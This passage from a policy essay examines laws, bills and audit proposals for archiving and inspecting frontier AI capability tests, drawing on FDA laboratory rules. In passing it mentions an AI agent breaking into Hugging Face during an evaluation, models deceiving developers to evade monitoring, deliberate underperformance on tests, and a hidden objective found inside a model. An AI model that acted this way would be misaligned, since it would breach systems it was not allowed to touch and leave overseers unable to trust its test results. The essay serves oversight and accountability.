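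Other parts of the law may encourage companies to keep more records. Large frontier developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the state can seek a penalty if a company promises in its framework to archive transcripts and does not. The attorney general can also seek a penalty for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Records would help a company show that it met this exception, but the attorney general would find it harder to prove a statement false if the records were gone.

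The amendment also cut the 2025 text's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

New York's new AI office, DIGIT, will receive a confidential summary of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to restore part of the original rule by regulation. It is unclear, however, whether a power to require reports would let it make companies keep transcripts.

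New York has also created a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports initial backing of $55 million for the centre. The centre could partly make up for missing records by testing a model itself, but this would not show what the company's staff had found before release.

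### Incidents during tests

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, but the definition excludes many failures that can occur in a test. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

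In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. New York's definition would probably not cover a similar breach either, unless someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic.

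It makes sense to exempt what happens inside a test from reporting, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and might try less hard to find it if they had to report it every time. That reason does not apply once the model has broken into someone else's computers.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and model reports it requires as identical to New York's. SB 53 also has the same five-year rule for redacted information and no general duty to keep test records. It gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. It also gives employees whistleblower protections that New York's law lacks, which could matter for testing because an employee may know about runs the company left out of its report.

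Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance. To confirm that a company carried out the tests in its framework, an auditor will need some evidence of them, so the audits could give companies a practical reason to keep records, at least until the auditor has finished.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than any of these state laws. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to documenting their model evaluations and the results, along with the model's design and safeguards, and to keeping the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the EU market. They also agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model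 before release.

That report should include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. For the hacking test, five of the 400 transcripts would give its staff some idea of how the model behaved. If the model had refused in half of the runs, the chance that none of the five would show a refusal is about:

0.5⁵ = 0.03

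Five samples are much less useful for finding something rare. If the model had cheated in four of the 400 runs, the sample would miss all four about 95 percent of the time. The AI Office could request more transcripts, but only if the company still had them. A duty to keep a description of an evaluation does not require the company to keep every transcript.

The AI Act allows the Commission to request documentation from a developer. If the documentation is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Running the test again would show what the model can do, but not whether the developer had honestly reported the first test.

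### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give outsiders more access to test records than the state laws do. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with their own frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

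The auditor would have timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. But the company could require the auditor to read the records on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for records that could help someone build a weapon, but they would make it harder to check the auditor's conclusions afterwards. The company would have to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. This is the same period as in New York's original rule, but it would apply to the auditor's report and not to the tests.

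The largest developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. This would apply to companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would only check that a company had followed its framework, so if the framework called for ten poorly designed tests, only the verifier would have to object.

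The verifier would report at least every six months and describe any material limits on its access. Both the company and the verifier would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Federal officials could ask to see them without redactions, and could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings. The 400 transcripts would presumably count as supporting materials if the verifier had relied on them. If the company had never shown the verifier an embarrassing set of runs, it could argue that those runs did not support the report and could be deleted.

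The verification section sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, but its list of violations omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to officials. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the list does include a subsection that developers cannot violate, since it only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. The U.S. Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to comply, but an order would be of little use if the company had already deleted the transcripts.

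The bill also defines incidents more broadly than New York does. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so companies would probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

These are still proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats then won a majority in the House. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

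The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could change what states can require. The original bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That would probably stop New York from restoring its rule on test records. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but she had not yet published the text of the new bill.

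MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another House bill, the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about their safety tests. The agency would normally have 30 days for its evaluation and could extend this by another 30. With access to the model, it could repeat some of the tests instead of relying on the company's description.

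The table compares the rules on keeping records. Only the middle three rows describe rules that a company may have to follow by January 2027:

| Law, code or bill | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| New York, original text | Details of tests and results, sufficient to replicate the procedure | Deployment plus five years |
| New York, as amended | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
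| California, SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
| EU Code of Practice, if signed | Documentation of evaluations and their results | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Verification reports and supporting materials, for the largest developers | At least five years |

### What companies and evaluators report

Since the state laws require only summaries, the amount of detail in a system card depends largely on the company. To make the cards more useful, researchers have proposed standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which is for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in. The standard covers matters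 such as how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how they graded the answers and how well people did on the same test.

A score has little meaning without the comparison with people. If a model answers 60 percent of questions about growing viruses correctly, that might be alarming if specialists manage 40 percent, but less so if students with a search engine manage 70. A reader of a report in this format could see whether the company's comparison was reasonable. However, STREAM is a standard for what companies publish, so a company could complete the template accurately and then delete the transcripts, or fill it in with false numbers.

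In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues recommended that every evaluation report describe who the evaluators were, what they examined, their methods, their access to the model and other resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports left out important details, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest or the kind of access they had. A finding that a model is safe carries less weight if the evaluators had two days with it and could not switch off its refusals, and readers can take these limits into account only if the report mentions them.

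The access that outside evaluators receive usually depends on agreement with the company. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. This helped METR look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, which would have been harder to detect from the model's final answers. But METR could not verify all of OpenAI's answers, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

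## Which archiving and inspection rules carry over to capability testing

OpenAI could limit what METR saw, but a toxicology laboratory has much less control over what an FDA inspector sees. The right of inspection is one of nine drug rules that could apply to capability tests. The table applies all nine to the 400-run hacking test, with rough judgements of their costs.

| Drug rule | Equivalent for the hacking test | What it could reveal | Likely cost |
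|---|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed before testing | A dated plan with the tools, the time limit and the danger threshold | Changes that testers made after seeing results | A few days of staff time |
| A legal definition of raw data | A list of records that every test must leave behind | Missing prompts, settings or transcripts | Regular updates as methods change |
| A register of all runs begun | An automatic entry whenever a batch starts | Attempts that the developer did not report | Low |
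| Kept failures | Crashed, refused and excluded runs, with reasons | Selective exclusion | Low, mostly storage |
| A named archivist | Someone outside the test team who controls the files | Late changes and lost files | Up to one salary |
| An independent internal unit | Staff who watch tests and trace scores to transcripts | Skipped steps and wrong scores | Several specialists' salaries |
| Material outside the developer's control | A code that identifies the model, and secret test tasks | A substituted model, or training on the test | Low for the code, high for a full copy of the model |
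| A right of inspection | Outsiders who choose which files to read and tests to repeat | False or selective reports | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
| Refusal of unsupported results | A regulator that ignores a reassuring score without records | Nothing directly, but companies have a reason to keep records | A repeated test or a delayed release |

### The plan and the raw data

In a rat study, the study director signs the protocol before the first dose. AI testers could likewise commit to a plan before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers at minimum to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party is useful when a public plan would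 reveal too much about the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would have testers also register how rare a harmful behaviour their test should be able to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 200, the chance of seeing it at least once in 400 runs is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = 0.87

Testers who want a 95 percent chance need about 600 runs. They are more likely to do the extra 200 if they calculate this before they have a reassuring result.

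A fixed plan can also hinder good elicitation. If the plan allows 30 minutes per run and the model is still making progress at the end, the testers ought to give it longer. GLP already handles such changes through dated amendments that state a reason. The main worry is that a developer will understate its model's abilities, so a reviewer can be fairly relaxed about an amendment that adds time or tools but should closely examine one that removes them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, publicly registered its plan with a time stamp and listed deviations from it separately, much as a GLP report would.

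Part 58 defines raw data by what reconstruction requires, and that definition needs little change for AI. But a law would also need to list specific records, or a developer could argue that nobody needs the transcripts. If a second AI model grades the answers, the list should include its original verdicts, because the model may give different ones the next time. They would otherwise be easy to leave out, since they look like calculations, which do not count as raw data under GLP.

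### A register of every run

A laboratory's master schedule can reveal a study that the sponsor stopped and repeated. A similar register would matter even more for AI, because a 400-run hacking test might take only an afternoon, which makes it easier to hide than a 90-day rat study. Suppose the testers try six prompts and get scores of 19, 22, 24, 25, 27 and 33 percent, and the developer publishes the 25. That score is genuine, but the 33 is a better guide to what a determined hacker could get out of the model.

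*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in academic research, where experiments are so cheap that researchers can try many versions and report only one. Researchers use its template to report how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. The same disclosures would also expose selective reporting in capability testing, although a developer with a danger threshold may gain from an unremarkable result, while an academic usually gains from a striking one.

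The testing software should create each entry when a batch starts, before anyone knows the result. Staff could still test the model with other software and keep those runs off the register, much as a drug company can call a study exploratory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how a company uses its computing power, so that auditors can look for undisclosed activity. This might expose a large secret training run, but 400 hacking attempts would probably use too little computing power to stand out.

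The register is of little use if the developer deletes the failures. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also requires a rule, set in advance, for handling malformed answers and refusals. Researchers might exclude them, estimate the missing results, retry the runs or count them separately. Retrying needs particular care because, if the software overwrites each refused run with the next attempt, the archive will hold 400 runs in which the model complied and no record that it ever refused.

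### Who keeps the records and who checks them

An archivist at an AI company would prevent testers from changing or deleting files after a test, and would find the files when someone asks for them. The archivist would not need to know how to hack a computer to do this. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, already calls for a documented archive of training and test data that experts can use. A company that lets AI agents work on its internal systems would also have to keep those agents out of the archive.

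The internal quality assurance unit would need more expertise. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who develop it. That makes the assessment more objective, but the company would still need a separate quality assurance unit to check the assessors' work.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors would report to the company's board, not to the managers whose work they examine. They could check the model tests, the surrounding systems (such as access controls and logs) or how the company decides on releases. Audits of the tests give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they also cost the most, delay releases the most and go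 out of date fastest. A company could hire outside specialists for these audits and keep a permanent chief auditor.

Internal staff can see material a company would not show outsiders, but they depend on the company for their salaries. Brundage and colleagues think this makes them too dependent to give the public credible assurance. They cite Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft parts for the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management. Similarly, the FDA inspects laboratories even though they have their own quality assurance units.

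A developer that keeps the only copy of its model could later offer a reviewer a different one, as Bolar switched its capsules before the FDA collected them. An outside body could store a second copy, but this would give thieves another target. An outside tester could more easily calculate the model's checksum at the start of the test and keep only that short code. A reviewer could then confirm two years later that the stored file is the one the developer tested. The checksum would be useless if the developer had deleted the model, and it would not show which model customers were using. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking that by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and released models.

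The test tasks also need protection because a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, whereas a rat cannot prepare for a toxicity test. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is that the developer will train the model to refuse or fail the test tasks while it can still do similar ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends that independent bodies hold some of the test material under controlled access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a reporting item on whether the training data contained test material, how the developer checked, and whether the check will still work for future models.

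### Inspection and refusal

Outside evaluators of AI usually get much less access than an FDA investigator. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The FDA would probably treat restrictions like these as a refusal to allow inspection.

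Evaluators often have little time, too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators see little more than the model's answers, and at the highest they can examine its internal workings and fine-tune it. With deeper access, they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. To repeat a test later, they also need access to the same model after the company has replaced it.

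Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would bring out. At the next, they spend months, read samples of the testing logs and repeat some of the company's own tests, so they could catch a developer that had published only its favourable scores. This level is the closest to an FDA study audit, and in both, auditors can miss problems in whatever they did not sample. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, but in January 2026 the researchers considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

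An experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests when auditors need to look inside a model. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and simulated a developer that sometimes replaced the real response with the response to a different input. This resembles a CRO replacing one volunteer's plasma with another's. Access to the classifiers' internal calculations was decisive for detecting the substitutions. In a separate task, estimating whether classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access. An auditor might accept extra queries in place of internal access for some purposes, but not when the developer may be falsifying the answers. The classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, so the results may not carry over.

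Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company denies access without a good reason. A capability test without records should still count as a warning if the score is high, but not as evidence of safety if the score is low. The FDA likewise expects to see unfavourable results even from a study it could not inspect.

### A low score questioned two years later

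Suppose that in March 2027 a developer reports that its new model succeeded in 25.5 percent of the hacking runs. The developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 28 percent, so it releases the model without them. In March 2029, after criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, a reviewer asks whether the testers' elicitation was too weak. The developer has kept its plan, register, transcripts and model. The transcripts show how the 400 runs ended:

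| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model found the secret string | 102 |
| The practice machine crashed | 60 |
| The model refused | 14 |
| The 30-minute limit ended the run while the model was still working | 96 |
| The model gave a wrong answer | 128 |

The plan, dated before the first run, counts crashes as failures, so the testers did not choose this treatment to get below 28 percent. The time limit is more troubling. With only 11 more successes, the model would have passed the threshold:

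(102 + 11) ÷ 400 = 28.25 percent

The register also lists a trial from February 2027, in which the testers gave the model an hour for each of 40 runs. The model succeeded in 14 runs, or 35 percent. The trial is not in the system card. With so few runs, the higher score could be luck, but the testers had a reason to suspect that more time would help.

A reviewer cannot tell from the records how many of the 96 unfinished runs would have succeeded. A specialist could estimate the number from the transcripts, perhaps by noting that in some runs the model had already exploited the flaw and only had to open the right file. But the reviewer has to run the stored model again to find out.

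She starts by repeating the original test, to check that the stored model and its old software still work together. She should not expect exactly 25.5 percent. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such tests is about:

√(2 × 0.255 × 0.745 ÷ 400) = 0.031

A second score within about 6 points of the first would therefore be unsurprising. Chance also affected the original test. A model with a true success rate of 28 percent would score 25.5 percent or less about 13 percent of the time, so such a narrow margin should not have reassured the developer much.

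The reviewer then gives the model an hour per run, with the tools the testers had in 2027, and it scores 34 percent. The testers' elicitation was too weak, and they had already tried the longer limit. With the best tools of 2029, the model scores 45 percent. The extra 11 points are relevant to how dangerous the model is now, but the testers could not have used tools that did not exist in 2027. If the model can search the web during the test, the reviewer also has to block pages published since 2027, because some may contain solutions.

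The reviewer needed the model to obtain the 34 percent and the records to learn about the February trial. Without the records, she could not have told whether the testers had overlooked the time limit or had seen its effect and left it out. The inspector of a finished rat study has only the records and specimens, because the same rats cannot take part again. AI tests are easier to check in this respect, because the model can be tested again.

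### Where AI differs from drugs

The FDA can refuse data because a company needs its approval to sell a drug. AI developers in the United States generally do not need approval to release a model, so a regulator that rejects a capability test usually has no application to refuse. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The government can still intervene in other ways. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

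Several proposals would change this to different degrees. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, had called for an approval system like the FDA's. Hinton says that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to satisfy the FDA, and that AI should face at least this kind of requirement, according to a Chinese report of the same interview, IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approval regulation, but recommends preparing for it before applying it to frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from an advocacy group, would require independent safety testing before use or deployment.

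The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to follow the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model, although they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. Anthropic's draft bill is weaker on this point. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could suspend the model. Until one of these proposals becomes law, the pressure to keep records may have to come from customers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems.

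AI also changes faster than drugs do. The compound in a finished rat study stays the same, but a developer may alter a model's tools or safeguards every week, and an audit of the old version can become misleading within days. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, the FDA's target of one inspection every two years would leave this many releases between visits:

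730 ÷ 110 = 6.6

Inspectors would therefore need to check tests around the time of each important release. They could inspect the archive and the internal unit less often, because these change more slowly.

Capability tests also have no counterpart to the official test guidelines that toxicology laboratories follow alongside GLP. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report a snapshot of current practice and accepts that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to the conclusion. Without a guideline, an inspector could confirm that a developer gave its model the planned 30 minutes per run, but not that 30 minutes was enough. The dispute over bisphenol A shows that scientists can argue for a long time about a test's sensitivity even when the records are in order.

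A positive control could partly make up for the missing guideline. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which one team of auditors had a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training data, while another could only send it questions. Only the first team found the objective that had been hidden in the model. Regulators could check testers similarly by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability that it shows only under good elicitation. If the testers missed it, their low scores for other models would be weaker evidence that those models lack dangerous abilities.

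Most auditing proposals draw on industries other than drugs. Brundage and colleagues take their main lessons from finance, aviation, food and product safety, and penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their computer systems. They mention drug approval, which became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, as an example of regulation that followed a disaster. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Charnock and colleagues do cite the British medicines regulator, among others, as a precedent for secure inspections on company premises. Permanent examiners suit a company whose products keep changing, but the drug rules give more detail on how to trace a published number back to the original observation.

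### Objections to borrowing the drug rules

The most obvious objection is the burden. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more, while the two highest could cost several million dollars a year. Companies that pay for audits voluntarily may also lose ground to competitors that don't. In medical device manufacturing, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that keeping all the raw images used to train an inspection system could discourage manufacturers from using AI. It instead recommends controlling how they manage data and develop the model.

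Storage is a smaller problem for capability tests. At two million characters each, the 400 transcripts would take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about as much as an ordinary external drive holds. The larger costs are for staff, security and keeping old software usable. A law could limit these costs by requiring full archives only for tests that a developer uses to justify releasing a powerful model. This would remove most of the burden from smaller developers and routine testing.

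Secrecy is a more serious objection. A leaked transcript of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, a greater harm than the embarrassment a hospital chart can cause a patient. Inspectors could also learn trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Software can also let auditors test a model without seeing its weights, but Brundage and colleagues note that trials of one such system have so far used only small models that were not in commercial use. For now, inspectors would have to read the most dangerous transcripts on the company's premises. Destroying those transcripts would keep them from leaking, but it would also remove the evidence for the most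 important tests.

Critics can also object that companies will learn to produce perfect files for poor tests. In financial auditing, regulators have repeatedly found auditors following procedures without noticing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and try to make the model misbehave. Someone would still have to decide how much testing is enough. Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria for evaluating companies' internal models and decide when one is safe enough. The drug rules do not settle that question, since GLP inspectors leave the regulators who receive the report to judge a study's design. An AI inspector could likewise report that the 25.5 percent figure matches the transcripts, and leave a separate panel of specialists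 to judge whether 30 minutes per run was enough.
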